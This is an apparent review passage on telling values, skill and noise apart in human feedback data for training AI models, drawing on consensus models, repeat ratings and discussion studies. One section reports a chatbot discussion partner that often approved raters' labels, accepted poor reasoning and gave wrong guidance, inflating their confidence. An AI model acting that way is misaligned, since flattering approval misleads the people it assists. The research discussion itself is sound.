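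In a Guatemalan town, people's answers passed the test for one question about diseases and failed it for another. When 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%, and all the loadings were positive. The other question was whether each disease needs a "hot" or a "cold" remedy, a distinction anthropologists had long described as a Latin American belief. For that question, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative loadings. Romney and colleagues checked whether the other 12 might share a separate answer key, but that group failed the test too. The researchers concluded that these people had no coherent shared belief about hot and cold remedies.

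In *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014) showed that when there is more than one answer key, the correlation between two people's answers is the product of three terms: how well the first person follows their own key, how well the second follows theirs, and the correlation between the keys. Corrected match rates on true/false questions follow the same pattern, and the third term is 2a − 1 if the two keys agree on a share a of the questions.

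Consider two camps of ten people, all with a competence of 0.8. Ignoring sampling error, the rule gives these results:

| The two camps' keys | Corrected match rate between camps | First two eigenvalues | Loadings on the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.64 | 12.8 and 0 | All positive |
| Agree on 75% of questions | 0.32 | 9.6 and 3.2 | All positive |
| Unrelated (agree on 50%) | 0 | 6.4 and 6.4 | No single dominant factor |
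| Fully reversed | −0.64 | 12.8 and 0 | Positive for one camp, negative for the other |

Unrelated keys are easy to detect because they produce two equally strong factors. Fully reversed keys produce only one factor, so a researcher who looked at the eigenvalues and ignored the signs of the loadings would wrongly conclude that everyone agreed.

The second row is more worrying for feedback data, where camps usually agree about most things. Two camps that disagree on a quarter of the questions are right at the threshold, and would pass the test if they disagreed on slightly fewer. Small camps are also hard to detect. Suppose 80 people follow one key and 20 another, the keys agree on 60% of questions, and everyone again has a competence of 0.8. The first eigenvalue is then more than four times the second and all the loadings are positive, so the data pass the test. But the 20 dissenters get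 an estimated competence of about 0.2, and would look like people who mostly guess. Anders and colleagues warn that either similar keys or small groups can make several cultures look like one.

### Models with several keys

Anders and colleagues built a model that assigns each person to one of several cultures, each with its own answer key. A person's answer is their culture's answer plus an error, which is smaller for more competent people and larger for harder questions. The model also adjusts for people who prefer one end of the scale or avoid the extremes. Researchers fit it with one culture, then two, then three, and choose the smallest number of cultures that reproduces the eigenvalues in the real data. In a simulation with 30 questions and three cultures of 20 people, the model assigned everyone to the correct culture.

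They also asked 66 people how important 30 habits were for good health, and settled on three cultures of 39, 14 and 13 people. The keys correlated at 0.56 to 0.68, so the groups agreed about a lot. The largest group differed most from the other two in thinking it much less important to avoid genetically modified food and to periodically "detoxify" the body. But whether detoxifying improves health is largely a factual question, so the three cultures may not have different values.

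In *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, Gürkan and Suchow (2023) later removed the need to choose the number of cultures in advance by using a statistical prior that adds cultures as needed to fit the data. They also dealt with sparse data, a serious problem in feedback projects, where most raters see only a few items. Their model represents each item by a list of numbers from a pretrained neural network, so answers about one item help predict answers about similar ones. On ratings of leaders, it explained 17% of the variation for unseen people after training on 10% of the items, and 35% after training on 80%.

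The researchers applied the model to 40 datasets, including ratings of jokes, risks, foods and faces, and none was best explained by a single culture. These cultures probably do not all reflect real differences of outlook, since the model found five in judgments of hair colour. The number also depended on how the model treated individual raters. For the leadership ratings, it found six cultures in one analysis, ten when the researchers assumed everyone was equally competent, and one when they stopped adjusting for how widely each person spread their ratings along the scale.

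Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the original one-key approach to language models. They asked ten models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from ten countries would, using six prompts for each model, and compared their answers with real respondents' on 12 subjects. The models agreed with one another more strongly than people did on both religious values and science and technology. Their consensus matched the human consensus on at least 80% of the questions about religious values, but on less than half of those about science and technology. A developer who used several models as substitute raters could easily mistake the models' agreement with one another for reliability.

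Some models scored higher on competence than the average person. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that this means only that the models' answers were closer to the majority's. Their competence formula also drops the minus sign from negative loadings, so someone who consistently gave the opposite of the consensus answer could score as highly as someone who agreed with it.

### NUTMEG

Cultural consensus models were designed for surveys in which most people answer most questions. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, adapted MACE, the model that separates honest labels from spam, to allow a different right answer for each group of raters. The researcher specifies the groups, for instance by age or gender, and the model assumes that labels arise as follows:

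1. Each item has one true label for each group. Before seeing any data, the model treats every label as equally likely.
2. On each item, rater j either tries or spams. The probability of trying is the rater's competence, θ.
3. A rater who tries gives their own group's true label. One who spams chooses a label out of habit, such as always clicking "no".

For rater j in group k, the probability of giving label a to item i is then

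P(a) = θⱼ·[a = Tᵢₖ] + (1 − θⱼ)·ξⱼ(a)

The bracket equals 1 if a is the group's true label T and 0 otherwise, and ξ is how often the rater chooses label a when spamming. Fitting the model means finding the competences, habits and group labels that best explain the labels the raters gave. Each rater has a single competence for all items.

Suppose four raters from a majority group choose A and one from a minority group chooses B. MACE would probably infer that A is right and lower its estimate of the fifth rater's competence. NUTMEG estimates the minority's true label separately. If the fifth rater has a competence of 0.8 and chooses at random between A and B when spamming, they give their group's true label with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. NUTMEG would therefore assign a 90% probability to B being the minority's true label.

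Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew each group's true answers. They created 150 raters, split 80/20 between a majority and a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels each. Each item received five labels from randomly chosen raters. The researchers varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed from 0 to 100%, and the average spam rate from 0 to 25%.

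As the groups disagreed more, MACE, majority voting and three other one-answer models became steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers. NUTMEG recovered most of them and remained about as accurate for the majority. Its estimates of the raters' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. This is good evidence that a model can avoid scoring careful dissenters as spammers. However, the test favoured NUTMEG because the simulated raters behaved exactly as it assumes, with everyone in a group having the same true answers, and because the researchers gave the model each rater's group.

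NUTMEG is weakest when there are few minority raters. With five labels per item and a 20% minority, about a third of the items have no minority rater. NUTMEG estimates the minority's answers to those items from what the minority said about other items on which the majority gave the same answer, which is little more than an informed guess. In a second simulation, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's answers when the minority was 30% of the pool, but even 15 were not enough when it was 10%. Ivey and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting enough raters from each group instead of just collecting more labels.

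NUTMEG also overestimated how often the groups disagreed when they almost never did, and underestimated it when they disagreed about nearly everything. The first error matters more in practice, because a developer could mistake a few spammers' clicks for a minority viewpoint.

The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues took ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouped the raters by gender, age, race or education, and trained classifiers to predict how each group would label new items. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on MACE's labels, majority labels or the raw data. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than the others. The researchers think this was because people disagreed for reasons unrelated to their demographic group, such as different views on whether an encouraging remark containing a swear word is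 offensive.

### From clusters to values

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) calculate how often each pair of raters agrees, sort the raters into clusters, and take agreement as a sign of a shared perspective. Using the clusters improved classifiers of sentiment, emotion and hate speech across 40 datasets in 18 languages. But the researchers set the number of clusters by the smallest number of raters on any item, often three, regardless of how many perspectives the raters had. They also scored the classifiers against majority labels. The clusters may help predict those labels, but this doesn't show that they correspond to perspectives.

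Even a stable, well-separated cluster can have several causes. In the dosage example, suppose a training course taught one group of raters from an outdated dosing table. Like the lay rater, they choose A because they don't know its dose is wrong. A second group, like the third rater, knows the dose is wrong and chooses A anyway. If this pattern holds across many medical questions, the two groups have the same answer key. Every model described here uses only the key and how closely each rater follows it, so both groups would get the same scores. NUTMEG would correctly score the raters as careful, but its "true label" for the first group would be a medical error.

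This has happened in a study of bleeding after childbirth. For *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009) asked 135 local women and traditional birth attendants 234 yes/no questions on the subject. Their answers easily passed the test for a single key, with a first eigenvalue more than five times the second and no negative loadings. According to that key, evil spirits cause life-threatening bleeding, and the family should respond by calling a traditional healer. Of the local women, 84% blamed spirits, as did 78% of the traditional attendants. None of the 14 doctors, nurses and other trained attendants in the study did.

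The groups seemed to want the same thing. Nearly all the local women and traditional attendants agreed that excessive bleeding needed an urgent response. They differed from the trained attendants mainly in what they believed about causes and treatment. For example, 93% of the trained attendants said that a retained placenta could cause forceful bleeding, compared with 37% of the local women and 32% of the traditional attendants. A model with separate answer keys for trained and untrained people would describe this disagreement accurately, but a developer who treated both keys as equally valid would leave a dangerous mistake uncorrected.

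The keys were also very similar. The trained attendants' answers differed significantly from the local women's on only 20 of the 234 questions, and from the traditional attendants' on 15. These few differences concerned how to keep women alive. Sibley and colleagues knew who had medical training and analysed those people separately. In a pooled analysis, such a small group with such a similar key could easily have gone unnoticed.

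Demographic groups are also a poor guide to values. Gürkan and Suchow found that age, gender and similar characteristics gave little insight into the clusters in their leadership ratings. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2024) sorted 2,105 surveyed US adults into four clusters of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. Age, gender and location did not explain who belonged to which cluster either. A developer who gave each demographic group its own right answers would put people who disagree in the same group and split up others who agree.

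Some of those clusters may not represent viewpoints either. On the most divisive question in each of five sections, the third cluster's consensus was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fourth's was between 0.89 and 0.97. These two clusters could be committed pessimists and optimists about AI, or people who tended to tick the same end of every scale.

### Evidence from outside the labels

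The simplest way to find out why a group has its own key is to ask its members questions with known answers on the same subject. In the dosage example, a developer could ask raters for the medicine's maximum daily dose. If those who chose A get it wrong, they probably didn't recognise the error. If they get it right, a difference in priorities is more likely, though they may still have read the answer too quickly to notice the error. The subject must match closely because, as Romney and colleagues point out, people who know a lot about sailing may not know much about tennis.

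Outcomes can help when there is no agreed answer in advance. Records of which treatments stopped the bleeding could show whose beliefs about causes were right, even if every rater had been confident. This works only for the factual part of a disagreement. If records showed that a blunt answer leads more patients to take the correct dose but also frightens more of them, raters could accept both findings and still disagree about which answer was better.

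A third option is to give raters the missing information and see who changes their mind, as the lay rater would on hearing about the dosage error. This test can miss a competence gap when a rater differs from the nurse in both knowledge and priorities. A rater who overlooks the error and weights accuracy at 0.4 and reassurance at 0.6 scores A at +0.6 before hearing about it and +0.2 afterwards. They choose A both times, so only the question about the maximum dose could reveal that they hadn't known it.

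## What does asking the same rater twice reveal?

A developer can test a rater's consistency by showing them the same item again later, without their earlier answer. The rater's values and knowledge probably haven't changed in between, so a different answer is mostly noise. Spam filters that compare raters with one another can penalise unusual opinions. A repeat test avoids this, because a rater who always disagrees with the majority can still give the same answer both times. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, argue that projects should measure raters' agreement with themselves as well as with one another.

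### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide the variation between people's judgments into three parts. Level noise is a difference in raters' averages, as when one rater scores everything ten points lower than a colleague. Pattern noise is a difference in how raters respond to particular cases, as when one is stricter about medical advice and the other about jokes. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times.

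"Noise" in this broad sense includes stable differences in values and skill. The only part that excludes them is occasion noise, which is what a repeat test measures.

If each rater sees each item once, a researcher can estimate level noise from the raters' averages but can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise. For example, when a usually lenient rater gives a medical answer a low score, a second rating of the same answer helps show whether the rater is always strict about medicine or misread the answer the first time.

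### Subtracting noise from disagreement

Suppose raters who choose between two responses repeat their choice 82% of the time. The simplest explanation is that each rater has a stable choice for every pair and slips 10% of the time. A rater then gives the same answer twice by slipping neither time or both times, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

Two such raters will agree 82% of the time on pairs where their stable choices match, and 18% of the time where they differ. If they agree on 66% of all pairs, the share m on which their stable choices match is given by

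0.82m + 0.18(1 − m) = 0.66

m = (0.66 − 0.18) / 0.64 = 0.75

Their stable choices therefore differ on the other 25% of pairs. More labels from the same two people would average out the slips but leave this 25% in place. The calculation doesn't show whether this disagreement comes from values, skill or interpretation. In the dosage example, the lay rater would usually choose A again, because they still wouldn't know the correct dose. The third rater would usually choose A again too, despite knowing that the dose is wrong.

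The answer depends heavily on the repeat rate. If raters repeated 90% of their earlier choices because they remembered some of them, the same 66% agreement would imply that their stable choices differ on 30% of pairs. The calculation also assumes that slips are equally likely on every pair. If raters slip mostly on close calls, where their stable choices are also more likely to differ, the calculation underestimates how often those choices differ.

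To limit the effect of memory, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and using a different session where possible. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. This many repeats is enough to estimate an 82% repeat rate for the whole pool to within about 3 percentage points. Estimates for individuals are much less precise, since a rater whose true rate is 82% could easily score anywhere from 65% to 95% on 20 repeats. Repeats can also create some of the noise they are used to measure. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that the extra work can make raters careless, or lead them to relax their standards when tired.

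### How consistent are raters?

Self-agreement varies a lot with the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rescored some pairs after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and the average change was at most a third of a point. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person who sorted news articles by topic twice had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80 with their own earlier labels. GPT-4o reached 0.93, so it was more consistent than the person, though not necessarily more accurate.

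Experts can be much less consistent when the task calls for interpretation. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. The boundaries were fairly stable, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but the kappas for the labels were only 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had devised the labels, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the changes.

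Many of the changes followed a pattern. In two of the myths, the expert often used the same labels in a similar order but started them one step earlier or later. Shvets studied only one person, so other experts may behave differently. But the result shows that a low repeat rate doesn't have to mean the rater was clicking at random.

### Inconsistent ratings in feedback data

Feedback datasets seldom include deliberate repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones. They used PRISM, in which people from many countries scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot. Both use a 100-point scale. The researchers used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs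 out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

These figures probably overstate noise, because many of the pairs differed in ways that could justify different scores. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the rater may have thought one response was better. The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. In four of those pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other.

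In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were all identical, yet the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. The researchers sorted these cases into four types:

| Type | What happened | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no real preference but had to give a score | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
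| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot, based on whatever stood out | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the response or misunderstood the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
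| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cared about the issue but had not settled on a view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions had little relation to their own earlier answers. The idea is useful for feedback data because having no view on a greeting doesn't make a rater unskilled or put them in the minority, and a better question would not uncover a hidden preference.

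The counts are less convincing than the categories. The researchers classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. This largely guaranteed that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, would be classed as non-attitudes, a result the researchers see as support for their scheme. Some scores may also have changed because of context. One rater scored the same reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" once at 100 and once at 50, and may have been judging the earlier advice as well. The researchers also examined only inconsistent cases, so the 44 cases do not show how often people give the same score twice.

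### Changing the wording

A framing check repeats a question in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven PluriHarms pairs to be equivalent requests. A rater's two scores for these pairs differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

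The researchers interpret such differences as constructed preferences, but a competence gap could also produce them. Someone who knows how reactors work would recognise both requests as dangerous, while someone who doesn't may react to "ignoring alarms" but miss the danger in the more technical version. Differences of over 30 points were most common for the reactor pair (24%) and a pair about finding weaknesses in software (22%), compared with only 5% for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, which nearly everyone considered harmless. Asking raters what suppressing an automatic shutdown does would help separate the two explanations.

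In the four pairs with a real difference, raters scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points above the more harmful one 7.9% of the time. These reversals are better evidence that raters were inattentive or had no preference, though one researcher decided which prompt was more harmful, and a rater could reasonably disagree.

### Does filtering remove noise or a viewpoint?

The most important result in Ghafouri and colleagues' paper is that inconsistent raters were also more permissive. On average, the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Removing the less consistent raters makes the data more accurate if they are just noisier, but if they have a stable, more permissive view of harm, it also removes that view.

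The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the measure of inconsistency doesn't use repeat ratings. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores chosen at random. They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

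Suppose two raters each score five self-harm prompts, ranging from a worried parent's question to a request for instructions, and five harmless prompts on other subjects. Both give all the harmless prompts 0. The strict rater gives every self-harm prompt 90, while the discriminating rater gives them 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90 in order of danger. The ratio of variance within the self-harm theme to variance across all ten prompts is 0 for the strict rater and 1 for the discriminating rater, whose variance is 1,250 in both cases. The discriminating rater therefore looks random and permissive, but might give the same ten scores if asked again.

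Filtering also changed some of the final labels. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. Compared with votes drawn from all raters, the majority label flipped for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of labels, but this seems to combine both sets of flips, since 17 plus 11 is about that share of the dataset's 150 prompts. Removing the less consistent half flipped only the 17, or about 11%, and using a random half of the raters would also flip some labels. The 13-point figure is likewise the gap between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

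Raters' demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in their consistency. Filtering out inconsistent raters would therefore probably not exclude an obvious demographic group, but it could still exclude people who are more permissive about harm, whatever their background.

A fairer test would average each permissive rater's scores over several ratings of the same prompts. If the averages stayed low, the permissiveness would be stable, and a developer would have to decide whether to respect it. Even then, removing the least consistent raters would have a drawback. In the dosage example, the scores for A over B were −0.4 for the nurse, +0.3 for the lay rater and +0.2 for the third rater. If all three had normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, they would repeat their choices 83%, 73% and 62% of the time. The third rater would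 be the least consistent because they see the considerations for and against A as nearly balanced. A consistency filter would therefore remove this rater, who noticed the error, before the lay rater, who missed it.

### Habits in using the scale

Two people can agree about which responses are better and still give very different scores, because one uses the whole scale and the other stays between 60 and 80. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models this by giving each rater a slope α and an offset β:

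score = α × reward model's score + β + error

The offset is the rater's baseline, and the slope is how much their scores rise as the reward model's score rises. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so PEBS moves each rater's estimates towards the average for all raters. The rater's own estimate gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate. If the two are equal, the result is halfway between the rater's estimate and the average.

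For 1,394 PRISM raters, this correction reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores from 25.52 to 23.33 points, or 8.58%. The reduction on PluriHarms was 9.66%. Predictions of which response a person would prefer didn't improve, because a different offset or positive slope leaves the responses in the same order. Scale habits can therefore lead raters to give different scores even when they would choose the same response, which is a good reason to collect comparisons. But these habits explain only a small part of the prediction error.

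Predictions improved for 71.9% of raters and worsened for 28.1%. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters, since people with few ratings and unusual habits are pulled most strongly towards the average. An offset may also reflect a rater's values. A rater who gives every PluriHarms prompt a low score may dislike high numbers or may think that fewer requests are harmful. PEBS can predict this person's scores in either case, but a developer who subtracted the offset as a habit could erase a difference in values.

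### The rater's state

Random slips favour neither response, but tiredness or distress could push many raters in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters who spend long periods reading distressing material may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data from raters. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and it is unclear how far it applies to people who compare chatbot responses.

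Suppose raters in a normal state split 50/50 between a validating response and an alternative, and 20% of the labels come from raters whose state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating one. The validating response's overall share becomes 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 53%, and collecting more labels would not remove this shift. A reward model would then score the validating response about 0.12 higher than the alternative, and training could amplify that advantage.

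A repeat test can miss this effect if both ratings come from the same stressful shift, because the rater may make the same altered choice twice. Developers could instead place repeats early and late in a shift, and before and after distressing material. If the rater's state affected the ratings, they would shift mostly in one direction, whereas random slips would go in both. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the hypothesis would be weaker if raters' choices stayed stable over time once researchers accounted for changes in topic, model and instructions.

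### Consistent answers to different questions

A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "kind" can pass every repeat test, and so can one who thinks an outdated dose is still correct. Psychologists call the first problem measurement non-invariance, where the same question measures different things in different groups. To detect it, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews with 10–20 raters and a statistical method called differential item functioning.

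This method compares people from different groups who give similar scores overall, to find items they score differently. Suppose nurses and lay raters give most responses similar helpfulness scores, but the nurses score kind, uninformative responses 20 points lower. General strictness can't explain the gap, because the groups score the other responses similarly. The nurses may interpret "helpful" differently, care less about kindness or be better at noticing missing information.

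Asking raters to score kindness and information separately can help narrow down why the two groups disagree. If both groups give these responses the same scores on each, they probably perceive the same qualities. The developer could then avoid the word "helpful" and ask which response a chatbot should give a patient who has to decide how much medicine to take. If the groups now agree, they were probably interpreting "helpful" differently. If they still disagree, a difference in values becomes more likely.

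## Do explanations and discussion separate values from mistakes?

Repeat tests and clearer questions can expose noise and differences of interpretation, but they may not distinguish a rater who missed an error from one who noticed it and didn't mind. A developer can do this by supplying the missing fact and seeing who changes their answer. In the dosage example, the lay rater does but the third rater does not. Often the developer doesn't know which fact is missing, so researchers have asked raters to explain their labels or discuss them with one another, so that anyone who noticed the error can point it out.

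### What a change of answer means

Scores are more useful than choices for this test. New information changes what a rater perceives (b) but not the weight they give it (w), so apart from noise

score after − score before = w × (b after − b before)

Learning of the dosage error lowers A's perceived accuracy by 1. The lay rater weights accuracy at 0.7, so their score falls by 0.7. A rater who also overlooked the error but weights accuracy at only 0.4 would keep choosing A, like the third rater, but their score would fall by 0.4, which shows that they learned something. If a rater's score doesn't change, they may have already known about the error or may not care about accuracy at all.

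Raters also change their answers at random, so the test needs a control group that answers twice without new information. Suppose each rater's noise again has a standard deviation of 0.3. Of the lay raters who first chose A, 91% would switch to B after hearing about the error, compared with 16% if they heard nothing. Among raters like the third who first chose A, 25% would switch to B whether or not they heard about the error. Without a control group, a developer would count that 25% as corrected mistakes.

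### Raters who judge their own reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, had raters reconsider their labels in the light of written reasons. The task was to decide whether one statement makes a second statement true, false or neither. Four raters with training in computational linguistics worked through 500 items on which earlier raters had disagreed:

1. Each rater gave an item one or more labels, with a one-sentence explanation for each.
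2. At least a month later, each rater saw all the explanations for the item without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.
3. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still endorsed their own explanation.

The raters wrote 1,933 explanations and later did not endorse 221 of their own. Counting each label once per item, 129 of their 878 labels (14.7%) were errors. Removing the 221 explanations raised Krippendorff's alpha only from 0.35 to 0.50, so much of the disagreement remained.

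One item paired a statement that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint with the question of whether preprints can cost as much as $5. A rater first answered "false" because the text gave a price of 5 or 6 cents. On rereading, the same rater rejected that explanation, presumably because the text gives only the lowest price. Two of the other raters still accepted it.

The method detects when raters change their minds, which is useful when there are no known correct answers. But it can't detect a mistake that the rater still believes. A lay rater who wrote that A was reassuring and its dose looked fine would probably endorse that explanation a month later, unless another rater's explanation mentioned the correct dose. Some of the 129 errors may also be noise in the second judgment, since each rater reconsidered each explanation only once.

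Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether software could find the errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision is a score out of 100 that rises as errors move up the ranking.

| Method | Average precision | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| GPT-3.5, reading the explanations | 17.6 | 21 |
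| Metadata Archaeology, which compares labels with known errors | 17.7 | 18.3 |
| Datamaps, which flags labels that a model finds improbable during training | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4, reading the explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| Number of votes from 100 crowd workers | 32.5 | 35 |
| Number of votes from the four raters | 40.8 | 42 |
| Number of endorsements from the other raters | 46.5 | 47 |

GPT-4 found almost as many errors in its top 100 as the human raters did, probably in part because, unlike Datamaps and Metadata Archaeology, it could read the explanations. Most of its false alarms came from items with more than one valid label. The definition of an error also favored the methods based on the four raters. A label that all four chose counts as an error only if all four change their minds, so popular labels were less likely to be errors.

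### Which disagreements discussion can resolve

In the VariErr study, raters read one another's reasons but couldn't reply. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, let 316 crowd workers argue. One task was to decide whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, which has no agreed definition. The other was to decide whether a sentence expressed that a person had lived or died in a place, for which there were official guidelines. The study had four stages, which started an hour apart:

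1. Workers labelled ten texts alone and highlighted their evidence.
2. The software put them in groups of three with one dissenter, and each member explained their label in a text chat under a pseudonym.
3. After a second round of comments, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or marked the case "irresolvable".
4. The group saw everyone's final answers.

The researchers counted a disagreement as resolved if everyone in the group ended up with the same label. They had expected the sarcasm cases to be harder to resolve, but found no significant difference between the two tasks. Workers' comments on the individual case predicted agreement better than the type of task did. If a group had an even chance of agreeing when nobody called the case subjective, its chance in the researchers' statistical model would fall to about 10% when everyone did. It would fall to about 19% if everyone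 blamed a vague definition, or if everyone blamed contradictory evidence. However, workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree.

On the task with official guidelines, discussion made individual workers more accurate. Two small control groups, of 24 and 26 workers, reconsidered their labels without discussion, and the second also saw how others had voted. Neither group improved detectably, which suggests the arguments caused the improvement. Workers said colleagues had pointed out details they had overlooked or assumptions the sentence didn't support.

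Groups that agreed were less likely to have settled on the correct label when their members thought the case needed more expertise. Lay raters could similarly discuss the two medical answers at length and agree on A because none of them knew the right dose.

### Discussion with a chatbot

*Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the other workers with a language model chatbot, because live discussion is slow to organise. Each of 133 raters labelled one item from each of the tasks from 2018, then defended the labels to the chatbot, which had instructions to ask questions and not to use outside knowledge. The raters could then change their answers.

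After a chatbot questioned them, raters changed 24% of their labels on the task with official guidelines, but only 6% on sarcasm. This would be expected if questioning exposes mistakes but does not resolve differences of interpretation. Where a correct answer was available, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 64.8%, a net gain of only eight correct labels out of 71. The study had no control group that relabelled the items without the chatbot.

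The chatbot sometimes misled raters by telling them that a sentence had to state a relation explicitly, when an implied relation also counted. Most of the initial mistakes were relations wrongly marked as present, so this bad advice could have raised accuracy by accident. But it can't easily explain the whole gain. Wrongly marked relations fell from 25 to 16, while correctly marked ones fell only from 18 to 17. If the advice had just pushed raters to answer "not expressed" regardless of the sentence, the number of correctly marked relations should have fallen more.

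Raters' confidence rose much more than their accuracy. The share of labels that raters felt "very sure" about rose from 58% to 85%, and confidence increased significantly on both tasks. In its most common type of message, the chatbot approved the rater's label, and some raters complained that it accepted poor reasoning. A developer who treated high confidence after a discussion as a sign of skill could therefore be measuring the effect of the chatbot's approval.

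### Uncertain raters and confident opponents

Discussion may be the wrong remedy if raters are unsure what an item means. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) separate this ambiguity from disagreement by asking each rater for a range of acceptable scores. The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity. Disagreement is high when the ranges overlap less than ranges of that width would by chance.

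For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, two raters who mark 0.2–0.4 and 0.6–0.8 are both fairly certain. Their ranges don't overlap, and the expected overlap is 0.2, so their disagreement score is +0.2. Two others who mark 0.1–0.7 and 0.3–0.9 are much less certain. Two thirds of each range overlaps with the other, slightly more than the expected 0.6, so their score is about −0.07. If each rater had instead given a single score at the middle of their range, the two raters in each pair would be on opposite sides of 0.5.

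Chen and Zhang tested the method on 50 pairs of words, which raters scored for similarity, and 50 online comments, which raters scored for toxicity. For ambiguous items, the researchers added context, such as a sentence containing each word or the comment that came before. For disputed items, separate groups discussed their scores and wrote new guidelines. Fresh raters then scored the items with either the context or the guidelines.

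| Most uncertain tenth of items | Remedy | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most ambiguous | Context | Ambiguity fell 21.4% | Ambiguity fell 25.7% |
| Most disputed | Guidelines from discussion | Disagreement fell 22.2% | Disagreement fell 11.2% |

A tenth of 50 is only five items, and extreme scores tend to fall when measured again even if nothing has changed. This tendency probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the same items showed no significant improvement when raters received the other remedy. Applying one remedy to every item worked less well. Across all items, context reduced ambiguity but slightly increased disagreement, and the guidelines had no significant effect on either.

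The two measures don't correspond to values and skill. A lay rater who feels sure that the dose is safe will give a narrow range, so a gap in skill can look like a disagreement between confident raters. The guidelines, like any detailed instructions, can also hide a difference in values. Under one guideline, statements about policies, as opposed to people, are not toxic, and raters may follow it even if they privately think some attacks on policies are toxic.

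### Did the rater read the relevant sentence?

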